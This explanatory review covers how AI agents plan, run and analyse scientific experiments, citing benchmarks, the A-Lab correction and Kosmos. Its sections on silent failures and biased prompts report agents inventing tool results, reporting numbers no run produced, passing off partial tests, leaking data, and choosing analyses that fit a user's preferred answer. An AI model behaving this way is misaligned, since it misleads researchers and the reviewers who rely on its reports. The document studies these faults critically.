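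An agent that uses retrieval bases its plan on published methods and databases. Biomni, a biomedical agent, draws on tools and databases it gathered from tens of thousands of papers. Chemist-X searches the literature and molecular databases for promising reaction conditions before anyone runs a reaction. Retrieval makes a plan more likely to work in practice, but all the current explanations may pass a standard test.

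Templates restrict the agent to steps that experts have defined. CRISPR-GPT, which plans gene-editing experiments, breaks a request into such steps and links them into a workflow. This makes the agent less likely to leave out a necessary step, but limits it to the kinds of experiment the experts anticipated.

People can also guide the design directly. In the Virtual Lab, a researcher specifies the title, expertise, goal and role of two AI agents, the Principal Investigator and the Scientific Critic, and sets the agenda for each of the agents' meetings. MAPPS, a system for materials research, lets scientists correct the plan. Such help matters most on new problems, but it makes it harder to tell how much of a good design came from the agent.

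Feedback lets the agent start with an imperfect plan and improve it. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this on experiments that switch off genes one at a time to find those that affect, for example, how fast immune cells multiply. In each round, the agent received the results so far and chose the next 128 genes to test from about 19,000. The researchers looked up each result in data from past experiments instead of running new ones.

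After five rounds, the agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had found an average of 21 per cent more relevant genes than the best conventional method, or about 17 more per dataset. One of the six datasets was unpublished, so the model could not have memorised it. The lead was especially large in the early rounds, when the conventional methods had little data to learn from. This suggests that much of the advantage came from the model's prior knowledge of biology.

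Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether such agents learn from results. They shuffled the outcomes before showing them to the agents, which kept the format but made the feedback meaningless, and performance did not change. Conventional methods also consistently beat the agents, the opposite of Roohani and colleagues' result. Different baselines may explain part of this disagreement. Roohani and colleagues compared their agent with neural networks, while Gupta and colleagues used simpler statistical models, which can do well with little data.

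More recent models do use the feedback. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (September 2026), hiding which genes had worked in earlier rounds lowered the performance of every language model tested. A system trained specifically to adapt to such results still outperformed them. Training may also help models choose informative tests. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* reports that a language model rewarded for information gain learned to gather information better, including in domains outside its training.

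The gene searches score the agent on how many relevant genes it finds, which is slightly different from how well it can tell hypotheses apart. King draws a similar distinction between Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the conditions that give the best result, and active learning, which looks for data that will improve a model. Most self-driving laboratories use Bayesian optimisation. An experiment near the expected best result may raise a chemical yield without explaining it, and an experiment that is sure to give a poor yield may still rule out an explanation.

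King's example of active learning is BATCHIE, a system that chooses which drug combinations to test on cells. In a screen of 206 drugs on 16 cell lines, data from about 4 per cent of the possible experiments were enough for it to make useful predictions about the rest.

### Testing where hypotheses disagree

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, May 2026) describes an agent that tries to tell its current hypotheses apart by looking for the experiment on which their predictions differ most. It does not calculate expected information gain.

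In each round, a small language model first proposes many possible mechanisms. The system groups them by type and keeps sampling until the mix of types stabilizes. A larger model then writes a main hypothesis and several alternatives, and suggests where to look for differences between them.

If confidence in the main hypothesis is low, the system picks the experiment where the hypotheses' predictions differ most. If confidence is high, it picks one that helps pin down the main hypothesis's details. After the experiment, it fits the hypotheses to all the data so far. It then refits them to random resamples of the data and lowers its confidence if the answer keeps changing. It passes the result to the next round through its memory.

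Kabra and colleagues tested the system on three sets of simulated problems. In NewtonBench, the agent must find altered versions of physical laws, which it cannot recall from memory. In the 57 enzyme tasks, it must find the equation that governs a reaction's speed. It can set seven conditions, such as temperature and acidity, but only some of them matter. In the 45 gene-network tasks, the agent raises or lowers the activity of genes and must work out which ones activate or repress which others.

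The table shows how often each method found the right form of equation, as a percentage. The language-model methods used GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, as their main model.

| Method | Physical laws | Enzyme reactions |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 67.6 | 35.1 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 24.5 | 5.3 |
| Equation fitting on fixed data | 24.1 | 7.9 |
| Bayesian experimental design | 11.1 | 31.6 |
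| Language model with code | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Language model alone | 6.5 | 0.0 |

On the gene networks, LLM-AutoSciLab recovered the whole network in 31.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 6.7 per cent for the best other method. Performance on all three sets fell substantially when Kabra and colleagues removed only the rule for choosing experiments, so the choice of experiments accounts for part of the lead.

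In the physics tasks, equations fitted to fixed data predicted the numbers almost perfectly in 74.5 per cent of cases but had the right form of law in only 24.1 per cent. Several equations can match the same data and still differ elsewhere, so an experiment helps to choose between them only if it tests conditions where their predictions differ.

Bayesian experimental design, which normally chooses experiments to maximise expected information gain, did much better on the enzyme tasks than the overall scores suggest. On the easy tasks, which use standard textbook mechanisms, it found the right equation 77.8 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent for LLM-AutoSciLab. On the hard tasks it found none, while LLM-AutoSciLab found 42.9 per cent. Kabra and colleagues attribute this to its limited set of candidate models. Expected information gain can only help an agent choose among the hypotheses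 it already has, so it can't identify the right one if that hypothesis is missing from the set.

Looking for disagreement, unlike calculating expected information gain, does not subtract noise, so it may favour a test with a large predicted difference even when the random variation is larger. This hardly matters in the main experiments, because the simulators used for choosing data return exact answers. When the researchers added noise, LLM-AutoSciLab still beat the other methods, but its ability to recover complete gene networks dropped sharply even at moderate noise levels.

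They also say that the system's strongest competitors need two to five times as many experiments as it does. That figure is less certain than the accuracy scores, because the main text gives the system's budget for the enzyme tasks as 20 experiments while the appendix gives 60. The appendix also lists one gene-network method that needed only 1.3 times as many experiments as the system.

All of this evidence comes from simulators. A real enzyme test can fail, vary between batches, or cost far more under some conditions than others. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks do not fully capture such problems.

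### Designs that cannot settle the question

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows how likely each result is under each hypothesis, but a flaw in the design can make those probabilities wrong. In their August 2026 survey, *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues argue that agents often check whether an experiment ran but rarely whether it could have proved the hypothesis wrong.

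Some hypotheses sound specific and include something to measure, but leave out the comparison that would show whether they are right. A survey by Ding and colleagues cites a benchmark in which models given only a topic and a research question produced hypotheses that drifted away from the eventual finding. The hypotheses came closer only as the models received details of the experiment. The survey concludes that agents often can't identify which design would test their idea until someone supplies much of it. Alternatively, the hypotheses may have come closer because the details gave away part of the answer.

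A confound is a second difference between the conditions that could explain the result. King's example is a fertiliser trial in which the treated plants grow in one soil and the untreated plants in another. In machine learning, an agent might change the method, the dataset and a training setting at once, then credit the method with the improvement. An agent can also make a comparison unfair by tuning its own method for hours but running the baseline, the existing method it has to beat, with default settings.

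In the yeast case, a confound could make test A as uninformative as test C. If the extra nutrient speeds up the growth of any yeast, growth is likely under all three hypotheses, so the result can't distinguish them. The agent would still calculate a gain of 0.53 bits, because it uses the probabilities it assumed. The agent grows the parent strain in every condition to check for this problem.

Low statistical power has a similar effect. Power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For a simple comparison of two averages, a common rule of thumb for 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent threshold is

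n ≈ 16 (σ / δ)²

where n is the number of independent runs in each condition, σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect. A difference as large as the standard deviation needs about 16 runs per condition, and one half as large needs 64. The 24 copies that Adam grew of each combination would detect a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Ding and colleagues find that agents often report a single run as if it were typical, with no estimate of how much the results vary.

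Poor measurements can also make a well-chosen test nearly worthless by reducing its information gain. Suppose noise in test A changes the chance of apparent growth to 0.6 under nutrient shortage and 0.4 under the other two hypotheses. The expected gain then falls from 0.53 bits to 0.03 bits.

An agent can also get a convincing result by trying many comparisons and reporting the best one. If it runs 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent threshold and there is no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Ding and colleagues note that typical systems do not record the comparisons they discard. King adds that changing the plan in response to results, which is the purpose of a closed loop, can invalidate ordinary statistical tests unless the analysis allows for it.

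The survey recommends calculating power in advance, naming the main comparison before running it and disclosing every test attempted. It also recommends repeating an experiment with only one thing changed, instead of asking a language model to review the finished study. The evidence comes from research on debugging agents, where rerunning a failed task with one step changed identified the faulty decision far more reliably than a language-model judge, which did little better than chance. Extending that result to experimental design is reasonable, but the cited research did not test it.

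The survey does not establish how common these faults are. Ding and colleagues systematically checked 24 systems for things such as whether the developers released their code and disclosed how they selected results. They did not check for confounds or statistical power, so their statements about those rest on a wider reading of the literature, mostly about AI research done in software.

### Inventing an experiment

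Inventing an experiment is harder than choosing well among known ones, and King distinguishes it from both designing and selecting one. In conventional design, a scientist starts with a known intervention and measurement, then decides on the controls, the number of repeats and the order of the runs. In selection, the scientist starts with a list of possible experiments or a range of settings. To invent an experiment, the scientist must come up with an intervention or a measurement that is not on the list.

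The results above mostly concern selecting experiments from the options available. The 2004 robot chose from 360 combinations, BioDiscoveryAgent chose from a list of genes, and LLM-AutoSciLab adjusted the conditions that each simulator offered. Language models can go further by reading instrument manuals and proposing procedures in words, but King judges that they generally recombine operations from their documentation or training data. He also notes that relatively little research has directly addressed inventing new experiments.

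Inventing an experiment requires working backwards from the hypotheses. The first step is to find something observable that would differ depending on which hypothesis is true, then an intervention and a measurement that would reveal the difference, and finally a procedure that the laboratory can carry out without introducing a confound. In the yeast case, suppose the nutrient helps only a little, and the agent suspects that the cells absorb it badly. More growth curves might give indirect clues, but a direct test would measure how much of the nutrient is inside the cells. The original set-up of wells and cloudiness readings cannot measure this.

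The five genes that the 2004 robot could not fully resolve needed a similar change of approach. The robot could only add chemicals and measure growth, and the chemicals needed to tell the remaining possible reactions apart were unavailable. One alternative was to purify the proteins and test directly which reactions they drive, as the researchers later did by hand for three of Adam's genes.

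## Running experiments with code, tools and laboratory robots

A well-designed test can still fail when an agent carries it out. The agent has to choose tools, run them in the right order, notice when something goes wrong, and decide whether to repair it or carry on. Mistakes can be more serious in a laboratory, where they may ruin samples or damage an instrument, than in software, where they may only waste a few minutes.

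### From a plan to data

To call a tool, an agent writes structured text that names the tool and gives its inputs. Before the tool runs, software checks the call against a schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts and the form each must take.

A schema catches a missing input or a word where a number belongs, but it doesn't catch a valid number that is wrong for the experiment. If the yeast agent sets an incubator to 37 degrees when its plan calls for 30, the call passes validation and the yeast grows at the wrong temperature.

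Zhou and colleagues describe four ways to organise tool use, which differ in how much the agent decides:

- Embedded: developers fix the sequence of tools, and the model fills in certain steps. In MatLLMSearch, for example, a language model proposes crystal structures and a preset pipeline evaluates them. This suits routine work, but the agent cannot depart from the sequence.
- Toolbox: the agent reads a description of each tool and picks one. ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, has 18 tools, while AgentMD has 2,164 calculators for medical risks.
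- Reflective: the agent examines each result before planning the next step. In a version called CodeAct, every action is a piece of code. If the code fails, the model reads the error message, writes a correction and tries again.
- Hierarchical: a planning agent gives tasks to specialist agents, each with a small toolbox. The Virtual Lab used this approach to design 92 nanobodies, which are small antibodies. Experiments confirmed that two of them bound better to variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

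Having more tools also makes it harder to find the right one. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark with tens of thousands of tools, on which search programs that are good at finding documents did poorly. Agents that relied on these programs completed fewer tasks. Another study they cite found that agents often choose a tool with more access than the task requires, especially after a temporary failure.

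### Making a new tool

If no existing tool fits, the agent has to write one. CodePDE writes, tests and refines programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe processes such as the flow of heat. Other researchers can reuse the resulting solver. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to modify programs in an evolutionary search. According to Zhou and colleagues, it has found algorithms more efficient than any that people had designed. TOOLMAKER converts code that scientists have published into tools that agents can call.

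A new tool adds the untested auxiliary assumption that it works correctly, while errors in a widely used tool are more likely to have been found already. AlphaEvolve reduces this problem by running every program through tests for the task, but a script that analyses one experiment rarely has such tests. The agent can create them by generating artificial data with a known answer. In the yeast case, it could simulate a strain that starts late but grows normally, then check that its script doesn't report slow growth.

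Even translating an old program is risky. Ding and colleagues discuss agents that convert scientific software from Fortran to C++. The translated program can run without errors and still give different numbers, so someone has to compare its results with the original's. Zhou and colleagues treat tool creation as one of the last tasks to automate. At the fourth of their five levels of autonomy, an agent leads the design of experiments and the use of tools, but people still help it create new tools.

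### Reproducing published research

Reproducing a published result is a useful test of execution, because the original researchers have already chosen the hypothesis and reported an answer. Ding and colleagues describe several benchmarks of this kind and others that use research-engineering problems.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Basis for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| SUPER | Set up a paper's code on a clean machine and run a given experiment | Hidden programs compare the output with the expected result |
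| ResearchCodeBench | Write code for the new part of a recent paper | Reference code |
| PaperBench | Replicate a whole paper | A rubric developed with the paper's authors |
| EXP-Bench | Carry out an experiment reconstructed from a paper | The original method and result |
| MLE-bench | Enter machine-learning competitions | Competition leaderboards |
| RE-Bench | Make progress on a research-engineering problem | Human experts with the same amount of time |

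Ding and colleagues reported in an August 2026 survey that success rates on replication benchmarks are often between 20 and 50 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives some lower figures for agents tested in 2025. Leading models scored below 20 per cent on ReplicationBench, which involves replicating entire astrophysics papers, and about 17 per cent on the bioinformatics analyses in BixBench. On PaperArena, a set of research tasks, the best agent scored 38.8 per cent, compared with 83.5 per cent for experts with PhDs. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these tests, so the scores provide a baseline for measuring progress but don't show what agents can do at the end of 2026.

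Reproduction also differs from the programming tasks on which coding agents train. When an agent fixes a software bug, a hidden test written by people usually checks the repair, and the task specifies the software environment. A paper may report only that a method reached an accuracy of 0.91. Whether a new run reproduces that figure depends on how the researchers divided and cleaned the data, how they defined accuracy, and which random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) they used. A wrong implementation can score near 0.91 by chance, and the paper would provide no way to detect the error.

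Code that runs is therefore weak evidence of a successful reproduction. Agents that try to reproduce social-science findings also do well when graded on whether the right files and scripts exist, and worse when graded on whether the result is correct.

### From a plan to robot instructions

A self-driving laboratory needs a plan that specifies every volume and position. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 worked with robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. The aim was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. The method uses lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, together with DNA and a mixture of chemicals. The test protein glows green, so its brightness indicates how much protein a mixture has produced.

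Each round went as follows:

1. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small wells. Each plate held 78 mixtures in four copies, along with controls and samples containing known amounts of the protein.
2. A program checked the layout, the number of copies, and whether the reagents and volumes were available.
3. Software converted each approved design into instructions for Ginkgo's instruments.
4. Robots filled each reaction well with 2 microlitres of a basic buffer, 11 of the variable ingredients, 2 of DNA solution and 5 of lysate.
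5. The plate incubated at 30 degrees, usually for 20 hours, and an instrument measured its brightness.
6. Software converted brightness into protein concentration and returned the results to GPT-5, which analysed them and designed the next plates.

GPT-5 designed the mixtures that went into the wells, and Ginkgo's staff wrote the protocols that controlled the robots. Smith and colleagues divided the work this way so that GPT-5 would explore mixtures instead of debugging laboratory software. They also had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed, because some failed the check in step 2.

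Six rounds took six months and used 480 plates. Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527 mixtures, although their counts for the individual rounds add up to 28,008. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives totals of 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures for the whole project. The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 calculated from an earlier paper by Olsen and colleagues. It also produced 3.04 grams per litre, an increase of 27 per cent.

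The baseline comes from that earlier paper, not from a side-by-side test in the same laboratory. The headline figure also comes from small tubes that people filled by hand, where reactions get more oxygen. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same mixture produced only 0.29 grams per litre, compared with an estimated 0.25 for the baseline.

Some of the saving came from decisions GPT-5 didn't make. Lysate and DNA account for more than 90 per cent of the baseline's cost, and the standard procedure used less of both than Olsen and colleagues had. At the published costs, that change alone would lower the baseline from $698 to about $560 per gram, half the total saving, if the yield stayed the same. But with less lysate, a poor mixture might have reduced the yield, so GPT-5 may have contributed to this half too.

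Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data-analysis software, more detailed measurements and the paper by Olsen and colleagues. Ginkgo's staff had improved the lysate and DNA just before that round, so it is unclear from the campaign which change mattered most. GPT-5 had suggested several of the paper's important ingredients before seeing it, which is some evidence that it did more than copy.

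It is also uncertain how far the result extends to other proteins. The researchers tried one of the leading mixtures on 12 other proteins and detected nine, six of them at levels high enough to see on a standard gel. OpenAI lists the focus on a single protein as a limitation and notes that people had to improve the protocols and handle the reagents.

One of the most useful improvements was to the measurements. According to GPT-5's notes, copies of the same mixture sometimes varied by more than 40 per cent in the first round. Staff changed the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17 per cent. Under the rule of thumb for statistical power, the number of copies needed to detect a given difference is proportional to the square of the variation, so going from 40 to 17 per cent cuts that number to less than a fifth.

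### The dispute over A-Lab

A-Lab, the self-driving laboratory for inorganic materials at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had weaker measurement than robotics. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days.

For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make it, and another model suggested a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction, which records how a crystal scatters X-rays at different angles. Software compared the resulting pattern with those expected from possible structures and estimated how much of the sample was the target. If the target made up half of the sample or less, an algorithm proposed a better recipe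 based on what had formed instead.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis soon after publication (Chemistry World, 2024). He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others for a full review, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined the 41 materials and two more that the Berkeley team had made with human help, and concluded that none of the 43 was new.

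Leeman and colleagues' main objection concerns disorder, where atoms of different elements share the same kind of position in a crystal at random, as sodium and potassium can when their chlorides form a single crystal. The database behind A-Lab's targets gave every atom a definite position, so it could list an ordered version of a known disordered material as a new compound. They judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. X-ray diffraction sometimes can't distinguish the ordered and disordered versions, especially when the elements scatter X-rays similarly.

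They also found that the automated analysis had fitted some patterns badly, and that known materials, or mixtures of them, explained some of the data better. They think researchers should seriously try to explain the data with known materials before claiming to have made a new one. A diffraction test provides little information when the new material and a known one would produce almost the same pattern.

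Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the results. He accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "novel" had meant new to A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They had reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, leaving four inconclusive. They also removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake.

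The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63 per cent. In PubMed Central, a public archive, the paper's one-sentence summary still gives the old figures, so an agent that read only the summary would pick up the withdrawn claim.

Part of the disagreement remains. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while the critics would often class it as a known material, so the two sides could agree on what A-Lab made and still disagree on whether it had succeeded.

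The corrected results are good evidence that A-Lab can plan and carry out syntheses. About 30 per cent of its 353 recipes produced their target, and its algorithm improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had not formed with the original recipes. But the results no longer support the claim that A-Lab discovered dozens of new materials in 17 days.

A-Lab tried about 21 recipes a day, while the correction took more than two years. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* uses the episode to distinguish speed from reliability. The software's results also affected which experiments A-Lab ran, because it stopped searching once the software reported that most of a sample was the target. A false identification could therefore add a success to the total and end the search for a recipe that worked, and faster robots would only have repeated such errors more quickly.

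### Failures without an error message

Crashes are easy to notice and often easy to repair, because they stop the program and usually leave an error message, but they can still be common. On UnivEarth, a 2025 benchmark of questions about satellite observations of the Earth, Stanford HAI reports that agents' code failed 58 per cent of the time and that 33 per cent of their answers were correct. If every answer had depended on a single run, 42 per cent of the runs would have finished, and about a fifth of those would have given a wrong answer without any warning. This estimate is rough, because agents may retry failed code or answer without it.

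Silent failures are harder to count because the output looks normal. Ding and colleagues describe agents that write a plausible tool result without calling the tool. One detector looks for signs of this in the model's internal activity and is right roughly 85 per cent of the time. That isn't accurate enough to rely on if invented results are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tool calls are invented, and the detector is 85 per cent accurate on both real and invented calls. It would catch 17 of the 20 invented calls but also flag 147 real ones.

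An agent may also take a shortcut, such as running an experiment on part of the data and reporting it as the full test. It may report a number that no run produced, perhaps by copying it from the paper it was supposed to reproduce. Or it may treat an empty or outdated result from a tool as valid.

Data leakage occurs when information that should be reserved for the final test gets into training or development. Queen and colleagues searched DiscoveryAgent's trace and found that the agent had leaked data in this way. Leakage also affected one of A-Lab's original 58 targets, the compound that its researchers removed.

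In the protein campaign, Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in two of the 480 plates, or about 0.4 per cent. In one, GPT-5 had changed a required volume and the reactions exceeded their intended size, so the researchers added a check to prevent this. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the wells. That mistake was obvious because the plate produced no protein, but a smaller error might have looked like an unsuccessful mixture, so the true rate could be higher.

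Different failures require different records. Someone has to set the dataset, the measure and the standard for success before the run to expose a shortcut. A reviewer checking for invented numbers needs a trace that links each reported figure to an actual output, along with the seed needed to repeat the run. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues checked, 83 per cent had released their code but only 38 per cent had released seeds or traces. Even a good trace covers only the steps that pass through the recording software, and someone must compare it with the report to detect a false claim.

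## Result analysis: turning data into claims

To turn experimental data into claims, an agent has to compute a statistic, check its validity and interpret the finding. A statistic is a number computed from the data, such as a growth rate or a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect). Checking validity means deciding whether that number answers the question, and interpretation means saying what the finding implies about the world.

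Suppose the yeast agent finds that the extra nutrient raises the slow strain's growth rate by 20 per cent, with a p-value of 0.01. The analysis is invalid if the agent counted 24 readings from one well as 24 separate cultures, even if the arithmetic is correct. A valid result still would not show that the strain has a damaged enzyme, since the nutrient might help for another reason. Claims that analysis is easy to automate are more accurate for computing than for the other two operations.

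### Kosmos and its 102 statements

The company Edison Scientific built Kosmos mainly for this phase (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025). A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks, in which agents either write and run analysis code or search the literature. Kosmos adds summaries of their findings to a shared record, which its developers call a structured world model, and uses the record to propose the next tasks. After up to 12 hours it writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a paper or the notebook containing the code.

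The shared record lets hundreds of agents build on one another's work without each reading all of it. An average run includes 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, which together involve 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked experts to check them without seeing the code or papers behind them. The experts repeated the data analyses and searched the literature for support. They judged whether synthesis statements, which interpret results, followed reasonably from their context.

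| Type of statement | Accurate | Percentage | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5 | 74 to 92 |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1 | 64 to 92 |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9 | 36 to 77 |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4 | 71 to 86 |

Mitchener and colleagues give only percentages, but just one set of whole-number counts fits them all and adds up to 102. With only 19 synthesis statements, the true accuracy of synthesis could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The gap in accuracy between synthesis and data analysis is still probably real. If the two were equally reliable, a gap this large would occur about 2 per cent of the time, assuming that errors within a report are independent.

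The synthesis score may also be too high, because the experts were instructed to assume that the context was correct. A statement could therefore pass even if it rested on a faulty analysis.

In one rejected interpretation, Kosmos suggested that the brains of cooled mice were remodelling their membranes to cope with the cold. The proportion of polyunsaturated fat in the membranes was 31.0 per cent in cooled mice and 30.0 per cent in mice kept warm, but untreated mice were in between, at 30.6 per cent, and did not differ significantly from either group. The expert thought the difference was too small and ambiguous to support the claim. A data-analysis statement was rejected because the agent had apparently mixed up values for some mice, which made a weak correlation look strong.

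The evaluation did not test whether Kosmos had chosen useful analyses. Mitchener and colleagues say Kosmos tends to make overly strong claims and probably confuses statistical significance with scientific value. In the company's announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) add that Kosmos is more likely to chase spurious correlations in longer runs. They often run the system several times on the same objective to sample different lines of research.

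Checking the output also takes time. Each discovery in a report contains about 25 claims. At 79.4 per cent accuracy, about five would be wrong, and no automated method can reliably identify which ones. Seven academic groups estimated that a 20-cycle run did work that would have taken them about six months, but that estimate does not subtract the time needed to find the errors.

### A cooled brain and a missing measurement

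In one Kosmos project, a correct calculation led to a claim that the data can't settle. Researchers had activated certain neurons in mice, which put them into a cold, torpor-like state that protected their brains from injury. They measured small molecules in the brains of six cooled mice, five mice that had the same neurons activated but stayed warm, and six controls. Only the cooled mice were protected, so the question was which chemical changes might explain the protection.

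Kosmos transformed the measurements to even out their variance, compared the groups, and found that nucleotide metabolism had changed most. Nucleotides are the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Cells can make them from scratch or recycle used parts, which takes less energy. In the cooled brains, several of these parts had become scarcer and several finished nucleotides had become more abundant, as would be expected if recycling had increased.

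Kosmos then tested the rival explanation that the cells were making more nucleotides from scratch. It looked for correlations between the finished nucleotides and the raw materials for new synthesis, found no strong ones, and ruled that explanation out.

But the data recorded how much of each molecule was present, not how fast the cells made or used it. Suppose a cell makes a molecule at rate v and removes a fraction k of it per minute. Once the amount L is steady, production equals removal:

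v = kL, so L = v / k

The amount doubles if production doubles or if the removal fraction halves, so a single measurement of L doesn't show which happened. Mitchener and colleagues accept that Kosmos could not definitively rule out new synthesis without measurements of flux, the rate at which material moves through the pathway. A follow-up experiment could track labelled molecules over time.

The calculations agreed closely with the original study. Nine of the top 15 molecules were the same, and the sizes of the changes were almost identical (R² = 0.998). But the human researchers had interpreted the results more cautiously, writing that increased recycling "could support" energy conservation.

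In a heart-disease project, Kosmos and human analysts each identified 32 proteins that might affect scarring of the heart muscle, and 31 were the same. Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant affects one of these proteins by disrupting a binding site for a small regulatory RNA. Here too, the explanation was less well supported than the statistics, because current databases predict no such site at that position.

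### One dataset, many defensible answers

Even a valid analysis may be only one of many, because researchers have to decide which records to exclude, how to measure the outcome, and what to adjust for. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call these choices the garden of forking paths. In a 2018 study, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

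AI agents make this kind of study much cheaper to run. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the US stock market. Each agent independently tested six hypotheses, including one about whether trading volume had changed.

The agents disagreed because the question did not specify how to measure trading volume. Those that measured it in dollars found a typical rise of 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 per cent. This choice accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in their estimates. Both answers can be right, because dollar volume can rise while the number of shares traded falls if the price per share goes up.

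Agreement between agents can also be misleading. All 150 agents fitted a trend line by the same standard method, whereas 58 per cent of the human teams in a similar study calculated relative changes. The wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged the trend line, though. The choice of model also mattered. When Gao and Xiao ran 35 agents on OpenAI's Codex, 34 counted shares, so a researcher who used only Codex might have thought the answer was settled.

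Gao and Xiao then gave the original 150 agents written reviews from other AI agents. Many changed their methods, but the estimates remained about as far apart as before. Next, the agents saw the five highest-rated reports. Estimates within some types of measure moved much closer together, but largely through imitation. For trading volume, 87 per cent of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

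### When the user wants a particular answer

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes two ways an analyst can go wrong: failing to find the truth and letting something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. Several experiments have tested for the second problem by giving agents a belief or a preferred result.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses that four language models ran on three datasets. Some prompts called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, while others told the agent to look for supporting evidence. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the prompt that most strongly encouraged a search for support than under the most sceptical prompt. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible had a modest effect.

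A separate AI auditor read the full trace of each run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. It rejected 57 per cent of the runs under the strongest prompt and 23 per cent under the neutral one. Excluding the rejected runs reduced the effect of the prompts but did not remove it.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents only a belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. One of their four questions was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration increased support, and those with anti-immigration beliefs the opposite. The gap between them was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared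 even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

The two groups got almost the same results in the first round. They then tried different kinds of model, and each tended to report one that suited its belief. Reviewers had little chance of noticing this because they saw only a summary of the final analysis and not the other 99 analyses. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of the reports across the four questions. Human experts checked a sample of 40 reports, and 31 passed by majority vote.

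Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration question but found that an anti-immigration belief barely changed the estimates. Part of the difference may be that they averaged all the statistical models an agent ran, whereas Miao and colleagues focused on the one it chose to report. The studies also used different language models, and Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt instead of comparing two opposing beliefs.

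One agent's conclusions changed much more when it was directly told to select results that favoured the hypothesis. The table shows in how many of 20 runs it concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy.

| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Anti-immigration belief | 5 | 4 |
| Instruction to favour the hypothesis | 18 | 5 |

Claude Code's estimates changed little, so the instruction mostly affected how it interpreted them. Half of its conclusions under the neutral prompt cited a preset rule for deciding whether the evidence supported the hypothesis, compared with only two conclusions under the instruction. The agent was partly doing what the user had asked, but someone who read only the conclusion would not know that.

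Pressure can also make an agent too sceptical. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) had a model write 480 reports from summaries of made-up results. When the data contained a real effect and the prompt demanded brutal criticism, another model judged the conclusions of 29 out of 30 reports wrong, compared with none under a neutral prompt. When the study was too small to show whether there was an effect and the prompt asked for signs of significance, it judged all 30 wrong, mostly because they were too confident that there was no effect.

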